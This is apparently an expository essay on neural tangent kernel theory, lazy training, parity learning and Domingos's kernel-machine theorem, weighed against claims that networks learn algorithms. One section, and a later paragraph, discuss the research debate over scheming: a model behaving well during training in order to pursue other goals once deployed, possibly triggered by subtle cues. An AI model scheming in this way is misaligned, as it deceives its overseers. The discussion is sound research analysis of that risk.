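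Jacot and colleagues proved the corresponding result for deep networks, working up one layer at a time. In this limit, each hidden neuron responds to the inputs after training almost exactly as it did before. They call this somewhat counterintuitive, since hidden layers are supposed to learn good representations of the data. The network's output still changes because a vast number of tiny adjustments add up.

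Lee and colleagues measured the kernel's relative change in networks with three hidden layers, trained for 131,072 steps on 128 images of digits. The change shrank roughly as 1/width, so these networks approached the limit faster than the 1/√width rate that the theory guarantees.

### The role of scale

A two-weight network has no width to speak of, and it was still lazy when it started at u = 10 and v = 0. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, explain laziness by the scale of a model's output and of its initial weights. For squared loss, their test is the size of

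κ = (initial error) × (curvature) / (slope)²

Slope measures how strongly the outputs respond to the weights at the start, and curvature measures how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. If κ is much smaller than 1, the network can remove its error before its slopes, and hence its kernel, have changed noticeably. For the two-weight network, the curvature is 1 and the squared slope is u² + v², so

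κ = |1 − uv| / (u² + v²)

This is 0.01 for the lazy start and 49.5 for the start at u = v = 0.1.

If the initial output is zero, multiplying the output by a constant α divides κ by α. When the network starts at u = 1 and v = 0, training raises its kernel from 1 to about 2.24. If we redefine the output as 100uvx, v only has to reach 0.01, and the kernel grows by 0.02%. The relative change is the same as in the run from u = 10, because making both weights ten times larger multiplies their product by 100. Chizat and colleagues show that essentially any smooth model can be made lazy this way, whether or not it is a neural network.

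In the wide network above, the scale is implicit in the factor 1/√m. At the start, the m contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is about √m and the output is about 1. Training can align the signs, which allows an output as large as √m. The target values are tiny by comparison, so the weights need to move only slightly to fit them.

With the factor 1/m instead, the neurons can't produce an output of ordinary size without moving substantially, however many there are. For a factor α(m), Chizat and colleagues show that κ is on average at most of order

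1/√m + 1/(m α(m))

With α(m) = 1/√m, both terms vanish as m grows. Infinite width alone does not make a network lazy, however, because with α(m) = 1/m the last term stays at 1. A different theory, called the mean-field limit, then describes the infinitely wide network, in which the neurons' weights keep changing and can learn features.

The choice affected what networks learned in an experiment by Chizat and colleagues. They generated answers with a small "teacher" network that had three hidden neurons and 100 input numbers, and trained wider "student" networks to reproduce them. With the factor 1/√m, the test error grew worse as the students became wider. With 1/m it stayed close to zero. (They also made a wide image classifier lazy, and its test accuracy fell from 91% to 57%, though the lazy version had trouble fitting even its training images.)

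Width matters as well as scale. Chizat and colleagues acknowledge that networks with more than two layers almost have to use the usual random initialization, because other scales make the initial gradients explode or vanish. With that initialization, training becomes lazy as the width of every layer goes to infinity.

*On the linearity of large non-linear models* disputes the explanation by scale more directly. It argues that wide networks with a linear output layer become linear in their weights within any fixed distance of initialization, and that this does not come from a choice of scaling. The two accounts can be reconciled because lazy training requires both that the network is nearly linear around initialization and that a good fit exists nearby. A wide network with the factor 1/m meets only the first condition. The distance its weights must move to fit the data grows with the width,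 so training carries them out of the region where the linear approximation holds.

### What the theorems guarantee

Three results support the lazy picture, each under its own assumptions:

| Result | Model and data | Training | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacot and colleagues | Fully connected network, smooth nonlinearity, fixed finite dataset; layer widths go to infinity one after another | Gradient flow for a fixed time; squared loss, or any loss whose error signals stay bounded | The kernel converges to a fixed limit and stays there |
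| Lee and colleagues | As above, but all widths grow together; the limiting K(X, X) must have an inverse | Squared loss, step size below a threshold, any length of time | The network's output differs from the linear approximation by at most order 1/√width |
| Chizat and colleagues | Any smooth model with zero initial output, multiplied by α | Gradient flow for a fixed time; for any length of time if the loss is squared and the model can fit any answers near its start | The model's output differs from the linear approximation by at most order 1/α |

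Strictly, the smoothness condition excludes ReLU, which has a kink at zero, but Jacot and colleagues think the condition only makes the proof easier. For a ReLU network with one trained hidden layer of width m, Sutherland bounds the error of the linear approximation. The bound shrinks only as m^(−1/6), so reducing it tenfold requires a million times the width. With suitable scaling, the kernel also converges for convolutional networks and for networks with attention, the central operation in transformers.

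Too large a step size can take a network out of the lazy regime even when everything else favours lazy training. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) derives a threshold of 2/λ₀ for a minimal linear network, where λ₀ is the kernel's initial value. For the two-weight network starting at u = 10 and v = 0, the threshold is 0.02. With a step of 0.01, gradient descent fits the example in one step and leaves u at 10. With a step of 0.03, the output overshoots to 3, then to −3, 8.9, −14.3, 27.1 and −27.6. These swings shrink u until the kernel is small enough for the steps to converge, and the network settles at an output of 1 with a kernel of about 7.5 instead of 100. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) calls this the catapult mechanism. In its experiments with learning rates up to about 4/λ₀, wide networks behaved linearly again after the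 first few steps, but with the kernel those steps had produced.

How closely a network follows its linear approximation also depends on the loss. Lee and colleagues proved their bound for squared loss, under which the outputs settle at the right answers. Classifiers usually train on the logarithm of the probability they give to the correct label, and some of their outputs can then grow indefinitely. In experiments with this loss, a network and its linear approximation separated early in training and drifted much further apart later.

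The amount of data also limits the result. The width that Lee and colleagues' proof requires grows as 1/λ⁴, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting K(X, X) and the rate at which the slowest pattern of error decays. If two training inputs are nearly identical under the kernel, λ is close to zero. Halving λ multiplies the required width by 16 if the proof's other constants stay fixed. That width is sufficient but not necessary, and a network with 1,024 channels per layer stayed close to its linear approximation on all 50,000 training images of a standard dataset. But in tests with 32 to 4,096 examples, the gap between the network and its approximation grew with the amount of data and shrank with width. The infinite-width theorems hold the dataset fixed while the network grows, so they don't cover a network of fixed size trained on more and more data.

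## The kernel reply to the compression argument

The kernel reply turns the theorems on lazy training against the premise that training favours short descriptions:

1. Lazy training from a zero output finds the exact fit with the smallest kernel norm.
2. Kernel norm and description length can rank functions in opposite orders.
3. Lazy training therefore gives a general procedure no advantage for being short.

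This applies to practical networks only if they also train lazily, or nearly so. Even then, it does not rule out learned algorithms. Training can still select a short procedure that happens to have a small norm, and would select it over a shorter but rougher one.

### Short programs with large norms

The standard example is parity, the function that says whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones. If we write a zero as +1 and a one as −1, the product of the bits is −1 when the number of ones is odd and +1 when it is even. A parity need not use every bit. Each subset S of the bits has its own:

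χ_S(x) = the product of the bits in S

Take strings of 20 bits and a kernel that gives identical strings a similarity of 1 and divides the similarity by three for each bit that differs. (This is a Gaussian kernel of a particular width.) Up to a constant factor,

K(x, x′) = (1 + ½x₁x₁′)(1 + ½x₂x₂′) … (1 + ½x₂₀x₂₀′)

because each bracket is 3/2 where the bits agree and 1/2 where they differ. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every subset S, namely χ_S(x)χ_S(x′) with the coefficient 1/2ᵏ, where k is the number of bits in S. The squared norm of a parity is proportional to the reciprocal of its coefficient, so it doubles with every bit that the parity covers.

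| Function of 20 bits | Description | Squared norm, relative to copying one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | A few characters | 1 |
| Add up the bits with 20 arbitrary weights whose squares sum to 1 | 200 digits, at ten per weight | 1 |
| Look up the answer in a table of random +1s and −1s | About a million bits | About 1,660 on average |
| Parity of all 20 bits | One line of code | 524,288 |

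The parity of all the input bits has the largest norm of any function whose values are +1 and −1, so by this measure it is less smooth than a table of a million coin tosses.

This happens because flipping any single bit reverses the parity, so an input's nearest neighbours all have the opposite parity. With two bits, the kernel predictor trained on three of the four possible inputs returns −0.78 for the fourth, where both bits are −1 and the parity is +1. With 20 bits, even if we train it on all but one of the 1,048,576 inputs, its prediction for the missing input has the wrong sign and is about 314 times too large in magnitude.

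### The bias towards low frequencies

A function has a high frequency if its output changes often as its input changes a little. Like the kernel on bits, other kernels break up into patterns, each with a coefficient λ. An amount c of a pattern adds c²/λ to a function's squared norm, and training learns patterns with larger λ faster. Smooth kernels give high-frequency patterns small coefficients, so these patterns add more to the norm and take longer to learn. Theorists call this a low-frequency bias.

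For the Gaussian kernel from the example with two training points, the wave sin(ωx) has a coefficient proportional to exp(−ω²/2) if the training inputs cover the line densely and evenly. A wave with ω = 4 therefore takes about 1,800 times as long to learn as one with ω = 1, even though their formulas are equally short.

For functions on bit strings, the frequency of a parity is the number of bits it covers. A kernel is rotation-invariant if the similarity between two inputs stays the same when both are rotated together. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) shows that the parities are the eigenfunctions of every such kernel on bit strings. Each parity's eigenvalue depends only on the number of bits it covers. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a fully connected network is rotation-invariant, and the parity of all the bits is hard to learn with any of these kernels.

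### A proof for every fixed kernel

A kernel without this symmetry might treat parities better. Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, gives an argument that covers every kernel chosen before training. For m training examples on n bits, it goes as follows:

1. Measure the overlap of two functions by averaging their product over all 2ⁿ inputs. The product of two different parities is itself a parity, which equals +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, so their overlap is 0. Each parity has an overlap of 1 with itself. Functions on 2ⁿ inputs form a space of 2ⁿ dimensions, so the 2ⁿ parities are a complete set of perpendicular axes of length 1, which mathematicians call an orthonormal basis.
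2. The predictor is a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₘK(x, xₘ). Whatever its coefficients, it lies in the space W that these m similarity functions span, and W has at most m dimensions. The training inputs determine W, and the answers only pick out a point in it.
3. Choose perpendicular axes of length 1 for W. The share of a parity that the best function in W can capture is the sum of the parity's squared overlaps with these axes.
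4. Now add up the shares of all 2ⁿ parities. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared overlaps of any one axis with all the parities sum to the axis's squared length, which is 1. With at most m axes, the total is at most m.

The average share is therefore at most m/2ⁿ. With 20 bits and 1,000 examples, that is 1,000/1,048,576, or about 0.1%. The predictor's mean squared error, averaged over the parities, is at least 99.9% of the error from always answering 0. Halving the error takes at least 524,288 examples.

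Each of these parities has a very short program, which needs 20 bits to specify which inputs to multiply. A learner that tried all 1,048,576 such programs on 30 random examples would rule out all but the right one more than 99.9% of the time.

The kernel predictor does no better when its training inputs can be chosen freely, as long as they are chosen before any answers are known. Hsu points out that other methods benefit greatly from choosing the inputs. If the answers contain no errors, 20 inputs are enough to identify the parity, because the answer for a string whose only 1 is in position i shows whether the parity uses bit i.

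The theorem, however, only bounds an average over all parities. A kernel built for one parity, K(x, x′) = χ_S(x)χ_S(x′), learns it from a single example, but whoever built that kernel already had the solution, as with the kernel that compared coin payouts. The bound is also weaker when the class of targets is small. Only 1,140 parities use exactly three of 20 bits, so the bound does not rule out a predictor with 1,000 examples doing well on them. With 100 bits there are 161,700 such parities, and the same predictor captures at most 0.6% on average.

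### Ordinary networks and parity

Practical networks usually fail to learn parities over many bits, as kernel predictors do. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proves that, for such parities, the gradient is almost the same whichever one generated the labels, and that a deeper or wider network does not help. If practical networks did learn parities where kernel predictors fail, that would be excellent evidence for the compression argument.

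This is because, with squared loss, the target affects the gradient only through its overlap with the slope of the output with respect to each weight. The squared overlaps of any one slope with all 2ⁿ parities add up to the slope's mean square, so a typical overlap is smaller than the slope by a factor of 2^(n/2). This factor is 1,024 for 20 bits and 32,768 for 30, so small errors in estimating the gradient are enough to hide the difference between one parity and another. In the 2017 experiments, according to *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023), a multilayer network did no better than random guessing once the strings reached 30 bits.

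*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) finds the same problem in any class of almost pairwise independent target functions, unless the input distribution is carefully tuned. However, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent on small enough batches can learn parities in polynomial time from a carefully prepared starting point that does not depend on the parity being learned. Ordinary training starts from random weights instead.

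Gradient descent can therefore fail to find a short program both inside and outside the lazy regime. This is a problem for the compression argument whether or not the kernel account is right. But parity is an extreme case because partial solutions don't improve accuracy. A network that has found 19 of the 20 relevant bits still does no better than chance. In chess, by contrast, a program that searches one move ahead already beats one that moves at random. Networks can also learn parities of a few bits through feature learning, so the failure on long parities is weak evidence about tasks that training can solve in stages.

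### Smooth fits to real data

The kernel reply has better evidence on natural data, where similar inputs usually do have similar answers. Belkin and colleagues trained kernel predictors on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The exact fit with a Gaussian kernel misclassified 1.24% of the test digits. A Laplacian kernel, whose similarities peak sharply where two inputs coincide, misclassified 1.57%. In another test, they used 15,000 digits and randomized 10% of the labels. The Laplacian predictor fitted every wrong label and still misclassified only 11.4% of similarly noisy test data, compared with about 9% for a perfect classifier and 21.2% for the nearest-neighbour rule. But both kernels misclassified about half of the images in a test on small photographs of ten kinds of object, converted to grey.

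Belkin uses a geometrical example to explain how a predictor can fit a wrong label exactly and still make errors only near that point. Suppose the corners of a triangle are training points whose correct label is +1, but one is mislabeled −1. A predictor that fits all three corners and is linear in between gives the wrong answer only in a half-size triangle at the mislabeled corner, which is a quarter of the area. In d dimensions, the corresponding region takes up 1/2ᵈ of the volume, or less than 0.1% when d is 10.

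Belkin's lecture slides *From Classical Statistics to Modern ML* list three ways to reach the smoothest exact fit: minimizing a norm directly, minimizing it implicitly through gradient descent, and averaging many exact fits. For kernel machines, all three give the same fit.

A preference for smoothness may also explain, without reference to program length, why larger models often predict better. A larger family of functions contains everything in the smaller one, so its smoothest exact fit to the data is at least as smooth as the smaller family's. Belkin illustrates this with networks whose first layer is random and fixed. As the number of hidden neurons grows, the norm of the fitted function rises until the network has just enough neurons to fit the data exactly, and the test error peaks there. Beyond that point both fall, and the fitted function approaches the kernel predictor.

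The kernel reply leaves a gap, because the size of the norm does not reliably predict accuracy. When Belkin and colleagues randomized 1% of the labels in an artificial dataset, the norm of the fit rose more than tenfold, but the classifier remained about as accurate as the noise allowed. They also proved that the norm of a Gaussian kernel's fit to noisy labels grows almost exponentially with the amount of data. The usual theorems bound the test error by the norm, so they give no useful bound for such fits. The kernel norm identifies which exact fit training selects, but it does not by itself explain why that fit predicts well. Belkin and colleagues also wrote in 2018 that it was unclear how best to construct a similar norm for deep networks.

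### The dispute over scheming

Low-frequency bias became part of the AI safety debate through an argument about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. The researcher Joe Carlsmith had set out a counting argument that training will probably produce a schemer, because a great many goals would give a model a reason to scheme and few would make it behave well for its own sake. Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning implies that networks never generalize. They gave the example of a network that generalized after training on 992 four-digit addition problems, even though almost every function that fits those problems gets most other sums wrong.

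They also answered the argument that training favours schemers because schemers can have simpler goals. If "simple" means short in a language that gives short codes to likely hypotheses, then it just means "likely", and intuitions about simplicity do not settle whether training favours schemers. They preferred to look at the known biases of neural network training, including the bias towards low-frequency functions. Such functions change little when their input changes little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues indicate that it has left the test environment. They put the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

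Belrose and Pope were arguing against predictions of scheming, not against learned algorithms in general. They even consider a hospital system that searches for a plan for an operation by generating candidates, scoring each for the risk of a malpractice suit, and picking the one with the lowest score. They argue that a more powerful version would find odd plans that exploit flaws in the scoring model, such as endlessly cleaning the room, rather than plot against the hospital. So someone can accept their conclusion about scheming and still expect networks to learn search.

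In the comments, Evan Hubinger, the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, objected that a sound counting argument counts algorithms rather than functions. As in Wentworth's counting argument, a simple function has many implementations. Nora Belrose answered that this reasoning came from Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run and which works quite differently from gradient descent. Hubinger agreed that Solomonoff induction is wrong in many ways and suggested replacing it with the prior closest to deep learning that is still simple enough to reason about.

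Belrose replied that the Gaussian process of a network with random weights is already such a prior, with the NTK to simulate training and perhaps some corrections for finite width. Hubinger said this was exactly the kind of counting argument he liked, but warned that it is hard to get from such low-level properties to high-level ones such as deception. Belrose had never seen an argument that did so, and told Hubinger to make it.

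Hubinger's warning also applies to Belrose and Pope. They use low-frequency bias to argue from a mathematical property of functions to a conclusion about deception, but their essay gives no calculation to connect the two.

Belrose's prior does have the advantage of describing a definite random process. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a forum post from May 2026, explains why this matters with an old puzzle about drawing a random chord across a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how one draws it. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the post gives counting arguments some weight as evidence, but less the further they are from how developers actually train these systems. Training usually begins with random weights, so the Gaussian process describes a real stage of it.

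Belrose also denied that there are objective facts about which algorithm a network implements, if an algorithm is something like a logic circuit, distinct from both the network and the function it computes. This goes further than the kernel reply, because without such facts the claim that training finds short algorithms has no definite meaning, even for a network that never makes a mistake. Furman admitted that nobody has defined a program in a space of continuous weights, which gives Belrose's view some support. But a description of a network's method can be useful without being the only correct one, and researchers can test it by altering a quantity inside the network and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

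### Smoothness in a learned representation

If practical networks kept their kernels nearly fixed, more varied training tasks would not push them towards a general procedure. Each new maze would be one more point to fit, and the network would solve an unfamiliar maze only if it was similar, under the kernel, to the right examples. The network could learn to search only if the steps of the search were already built into the kernel. Safety researchers would then have less reason to fear that a model will competently pursue the wrong objective, and more reason to study which inputs are similar under its kernel.

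The main objection is that a function can be smooth in a learned representation without being smooth in the raw input. In the two-bit example, the kernel predictor returned −0.78 where the answer was +1. Suppose instead that training has produced an internal feature z = x₁x₂. The kernel zz′ then gives all four answers correctly from one example, because the answer is z. This final step is as smooth as possible, even though the function of the original bits is maximally rough. A network could compute the parity of 20 bits in 19 such steps, each multiplying the running result by the next bit. It would then be running a learned algorithm, and we could not tell this from the kernel norm at the start of training.

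The same objection weakens the case against scheming. A cue of a few words in a long text may greatly change a model's internal representation of its situation, and a smooth function of that representation could then produce very different behaviour.

*Backward Feature Correction* (2020) proves that learning representations can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. It constructs functions in layers, each building on those below, that a deep network can learn from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. For at least 99% of these functions, every kernel method needs a number of examples that grows faster than any polynomial, even to reach modest accuracy. However, the functions were designed for the proof, and Belkin cautioned in 2021 that it was still unclear whether separations of this kind explain how practical networks behave.

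*Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) defends the kernel side more directly. NTK predictors often do worse than ordinary networks, and the usual explanation is that they cannot learn features. The paper attributes at least part of the shortfall to the simple form of gradient descent used in the standard theory. It derives a new infinite-width limit from dynamics like those of Adam, a widely used optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. In its experiments, this closes the gap. If this holds widely, feature learning matters less for accuracy than that explanation assumes. But equally accurate models can work differently inside, so we would still have to measure an ordinary network's kernel during training to know whether it stays fixed.

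## The claim that every trained network is a kernel machine

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, argues that trained networks are kernel machines even when their kernels change during training. His paper *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) proves a theorem that covers both lazy training and feature learning. If his interpretation of the theorem were right, it would settle the dispute over learned algorithms without any measurements.

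### The theorem and the path kernel

The proof starts from the earlier equation for how a network's outputs change during training, which holds at any width. Here Kₜ is the NTK at time t, and ℓᵢ′(t) is the slope of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output. For squared loss, this slope is the current error, f(xᵢ) − yᵢ.

1. At time t, the output on any input x changes at the rate −Σᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ)ℓᵢ′(t).
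2. Adding up these changes from the start of training to its end at time T gives f_T(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ)ℓᵢ′(t) dt.
3. Define the path kernel as the NTK summed over the same period: P(x, x′) = ∫ Kₜ(x, x′) dt.
4. Multiply and divide each term of the sum in step 2 by P(x, xᵢ). The result has the form of a kernel machine:

f_T(x) = b(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ(x)P(x, xᵢ)

Here b(x) is the untrained network's output f₀(x). The coefficient aᵢ(x) is the average of −ℓᵢ′ over training, weighted at each moment by how similar x and xᵢ were then. The theorem assumes only that the model's output is differentiable in its weights and that gradient descent takes extremely small steps.

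The earlier network f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂ is trained on one example, the input (2, 1) with answer 2. All four weights start at 0.1, and training stops when the output reaches 1.98.

| | New input (1, 0) | New input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training, b(x) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| NTK similarity to the example before training | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Path kernel | 2.22 | 0.143 |
| Coefficient a(x) | 0.42 | 0.61 |
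| Output after training | 0.94 | 0.097 |

Before training, the input (1, 0) is twice as similar to the training example as (0, 1) is. Over all of training, the ratio is about 15 to 1, because the network was learning to rely on the first number. The two inputs also have different coefficients, even though there is only one training example. Most of the similarity for (1, 0) built up late in training, when little error remained, so the average error that goes into its coefficient is smaller.

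### What Domingos concludes

In an interview that the University of Washington's Allen School published as *Uncovering secrets of the "black box"* (2020), Domingos said that gradient descent only memorizes the training examples and predicts by comparing new examples with them. He traced this kind of learning to the 1950s. He thought such learning helped explain why a slight change to a picture can make a network label a car as an ostrich. He also questioned whether deep networks discover new representations of their data, which had been their main selling point.

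He did think networks had advantages over older kernel machines. A network's architecture can build knowledge into the kernel, as when a convolutional network treats an object the same wherever it appears in the picture. He said networks can also bring distant examples together, which makes complex functions easier to learn, though this seems hard to distinguish from learning a representation.

Networks also store their examples compactly, in what Domingos calls a superposition. His analogy is the sum 3 × 5 + 3 × 7 + 3 × 9, which is quicker to compute as 3 × 21. The 5, 7 and 9 stand for training examples, and the weights hold only their total. The change in the weights during training is in fact a sum of this kind, because every step of gradient descent adds a multiple of each training example's gradient.

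But the shortcut requires the same factor of 3 in every term. That factor represents the new input's gradient, which stays constant only in lazy training. If the gradient changes, the sum might be 3 × 5 + 4 × 7 + 5 × 9, and the total of 21 is no longer enough to calculate the answer, 88. A network that has learned features keeps only its final weights, so it cannot make its predictions by carrying out the comparisons in Domingos's formula.

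### Coefficients that depend on the new input

In an ordinary kernel machine the coefficients are constants, but Domingos acknowledges in a remark on his theorem that his coefficients and b depend on the new input. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, object that this can make the model much more complex than a typical kernel machine.

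A formula whose coefficients depend on the input x can represent any function g. For any training input x₁ and any kernel K that is never zero, such as the Gaussian, setting a₁(x) = g(x)/K(x, x₁) gives g(x) = a₁(x)K(x, x₁), which has the form of a kernel machine with one example. The theorem still has content because it derives particular coefficients from training, but that content is already in step 2 of the proof. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, prefer to stop at that step and conclude that it is the network's rate of change at each moment that is exactly a kernel machine.

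For losses whose slope never changes sign, Chen and colleagues tried to remove the dependence by moving the size of that slope into the kernel. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) reply in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* that the resulting function is not a kernel. It accounts for the error at only one of its two inputs, so the similarity of x to x′ can differ from the similarity of x′ to x.

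Bell and colleagues give an exact version that also drops the assumption of tiny steps. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights in a straight line, and the training gradients at the start of the step determine the direction. They therefore hold the training gradients fixed for the step and average the new input's gradient along the line. This gives the exact change in the output, and adding up the steps expresses the trained network as a sum of kernel machines, one per step.

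The sum reduces to a single kernel machine if the loss slopes stay constant throughout training. Bell and colleagues meet this condition for classifiers by treating the logarithms of the probabilities as the network's outputs. The loss on an example is then minus the output for the correct label, so its slope is always −1. They also set the last layer's weights to zero at the start, which makes b the same for every input. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) requires a constant starting output for the same reason.

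The objection about coefficients therefore fails for these classifiers, but the dependence on training has moved into the kernel. As a network becomes confident of a correct label, the gradient of that label's log-probability shrinks towards zero, so the kernel depends on how well the network was doing on each example at each step. Bell and colleagues leave open whether the sum collapses for other losses, such as squared error.

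Step size mattered in practice. Bell and colleagues compared their kernel's predictions with those of a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. The match was close when they evaluated the new input's gradient at 200 points along each training step. With one point per step, which amounts to the small-step formula, the kernel's predictions were visibly off.

Training in practice also uses random batches of data and optimizers more elaborate than plain gradient descent. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the theorem to random batches and several of these optimizers, including Adam. With Adam, the kernel scales each weight's contribution to the similarity according to the size of its recent gradients, and the influence of past training gradients fades exponentially. The extended formula gives the network's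 output averaged over the random choice of batches. Its error is on the order of the step size for most of the optimizers and the square root of the step size for Adam. Strictly, the proof requires smooth networks, so it excludes those with ReLU.

The formula is better supported than it was in 2020, because these results greatly weaken the objection that it describes only an idealized form of training.

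### A kernel that contains what the network learned

Unlike a fixed kernel, the path kernel exists only once training is over, and it includes whatever the network learned along the way.

Guo and colleagues show how far the kernel can change. In one test, a network had to separate points on a circle from points in a disc just inside it. For each of several fixed points, they found the 100 training points most similar to it under the NTK. Before training, these came from both classes, as did the nearest points by ordinary distance. After training, most of the 100 most similar points had the same label as the fixed point. In networks trained on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs, similarities within each class rose towards the maximum and similarities between classes fell almost to zero.

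Once the kernel has a high value for two pictures because both show a 7, comparing a new picture with the stored ones is easy. The difficult part comes earlier, in learning to recognize both as 7s, as it did with the kernel that compared coin payouts. Bell and colleagues similarly think their networks mostly fit a transformation of the input space, after which only a trivial calculation remains. Fitting such a transformation is close to the representation learning that Domingos doubts.

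Guo and colleagues nevertheless defend the kernel reading, arguing that gradient descent selects features from a space fixed in advance by the architecture rather than discovering new representations. This is true but rules out very little, because the architecture also fixes the set of all functions the network can compute, including any learned algorithms. In the same sense, a programmer who writes a thousand-character program selects it from a fixed set of possible texts.

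### A search program that satisfies the theorem

Because the theorem asks so little of the model, it also applies to programs that search. Suppose a program for the coin task has four adjustable numbers, one penalty for each type of coin. Given an amount, it does the following:

1. It lists every combination of coins that makes up the amount.
2. It adds up the penalties of the coins in each combination to get a score S.
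3. It gives each combination a weight proportional to exp(−S), so that low scores count for most.
4. It returns the weighted average of the number of coins.

If all four penalties are 0, the 13 ways of making 25 cents count equally and the program returns 10.8. If they are all 5, it returns 1.0001 for 25 cents and 40.0001 for ten dollars. The output varies smoothly with the penalties, so gradient descent can tune them on a list of small amounts and their correct answers.

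Suppose training ends with all four penalties at 5. The theorem holds for this program as it does for any network, so the program's answer for ten dollars equals its untrained answer plus a weighted sum of path-kernel similarities between ten dollars and the training amounts. Yet the program also searches, because it generates candidates, evaluates each one and, for practical purposes, selects the best.

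The theorem therefore cannot show that a trained network contains no search. It would still hold if training had built the search, since the proof does not depend on how the model turns weights and inputs into outputs. But the example does not make learned search any more likely, because a programmer wrote the search and training only set its scores.

### How the data fix a function and how the network computes it

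Domingos's theorem describes how the training data determined the function that a network computes. But his conclusions about memorizing and comparing are about a separate question, how the network computes that function when an input arrives.

A straight line fitted by least squares shows the difference. Its prediction at any point is a weighted sum of the training answers, and a statistician can calculate how much each answer contributes. But a calculator that stores only the line's slope and intercept makes the same prediction with one multiplication and one addition, without comparing the new point to any training examples.

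To evaluate their exact formula for the digit classifier, Bell and colleagues had to save the network's weights after every training step. They then reloaded each set of weights and computed a gradient for every training example and 200 more for the new input. The network itself needs only its final weights and a single pass to classify that input.

The formula splits a prediction into one term per training example, but deleting a term does not give the prediction of a network trained without that example. Leaving out an example changes the path the weights take during training, which changes the path kernel for all the other examples.

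A defender of the kernel reading could respond by agreeing with Nora Belrose that there is no objective fact about which algorithm a network implements. If so, the kernel formula describes the network as well as any other description does.

This reply undermines Domingos's view as much as the view that networks learn to search. If no fact settles whether a network searches, none settles whether it merely compares inputs with stored examples.

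Altering a model's internals can also test one description of it against another. Suppose the quarter's penalty in the coin program is raised by hand from 5 to 100. If the program searches for the combination with the lowest penalty, it should now avoid quarters wherever it can. It should return about 3 for 25 cents (two dimes and a nickel), about 5 for 50 cents and about 100 for ten dollars, while its answers below 25 cents should stay the same. The program does all of this. Domingos's formula doesn't predict any of these results, because it applies only to weights produced by training, and these were changed by hand.

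An intervention like this can show that a quantity plays a particular role on the inputs tested, though a different description might predict the same changes. The experimenter must first find the right quantity, which is simple in a program with four labelled penalties and much harder in a network with millions of unlabelled weights. Even so, the intervention can distinguish a network that searches from one that only gives the same answers on familiar inputs.

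### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

If networks only compare new inputs with stored examples, they should fail on inputs unlike any they have seen. Courtois and colleagues looked for such failures in a task with a simple exact solution, in which the network must fill in a shape given its outline. One way to do this is to scan each row of pixels from the left and switch between "outside" and "inside" at every boundary pixel, which amounts to keeping a running parity.

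A U-Net, a standard convolutional network for turning one image into another, was trained on 10,000 shapes. The overlap between its output and the correct filling reached 99.8% but fell to 51% on a much more intricate shape, so the network had not learned the general rule.

They then simplified the task to single rows of 128 pixels with ten boundary pixels each, and designed a small network that could carry out the rule exactly. Layers of width 2 were enough to represent the solution, but with widths below 8, training found it only when the weights started very close to a solution built by hand.

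At widths of 8 and above, the network learned the rule without help. The 10,000 training rows were fewer than one in ten billion of the possible rows with ten boundary pixels, and none had 20. Yet the network's error was about one in ten million on 100,000 rows with 20 boundary pixels. The network had learned an algorithm that works outside its training data, though its designers had given it a structure that suited the task.

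The success was sensitive to changes in the architecture. Training failed to find a solution when the filter in one layer was enlarged. Adding layers produced an approximation whose error grew from about 0.0001 on rows with four boundary pixels to 0.01 on rows with 20.

Courtois and colleagues take their results as support for Domingos's view that networks learn only by similarity. The abstract of the journal version, *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2023), goes further and reports that networks cannot extrapolate, even where their structure would allow it. The results for widths of 8 and above contradict this claim.

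The failures count against the compression argument, as the failures on long parities did, but they are not evidence for Domingos's reading, because his theorem does not distinguish the networks that found the rule from those that missed it. The effect of the optimizer is not evidence for his reading either. In another of these experiments, the network had to tell whether the middle of a row lay between two marked pixels. After training on 1,024 examples with plain gradient descent, it was right on all 2,016 possible rows. With more than two marks, the network trained with plain gradient descent was no longer accurate outside the training set, and switching to Adam restored its accuracy. Courtois and colleagues had no version of the theorem for Adam at the time, but Guo and colleagues have since supplied one, so a kernel formula now covers both optimizers.

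The kernel view can still help explain particular failures. Guo and colleagues trained a network with six hidden ReLU neurons on the rule y = 2x + 1, using inputs from 0 to 1.98. When every neuron initially switched on at x = 1, the test error fell steadily. When one neuron initially switched on only above x = 2, no training example activated it, so training never adjusted its weights. It added an arbitrary amount to the output beyond x = 2, and the test error stayed higher.

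On this account, how well a model handles a new input depends on whether training has adjusted the weights that input uses, not on how far the input is from the training examples. The coin program can handle ten dollars after training on small amounts because the same four penalties determine both answers. If it had trained only on amounts below 25 cents, the quarter's penalty would have kept its starting value.

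## Whether practical networks stay in the lazy regime

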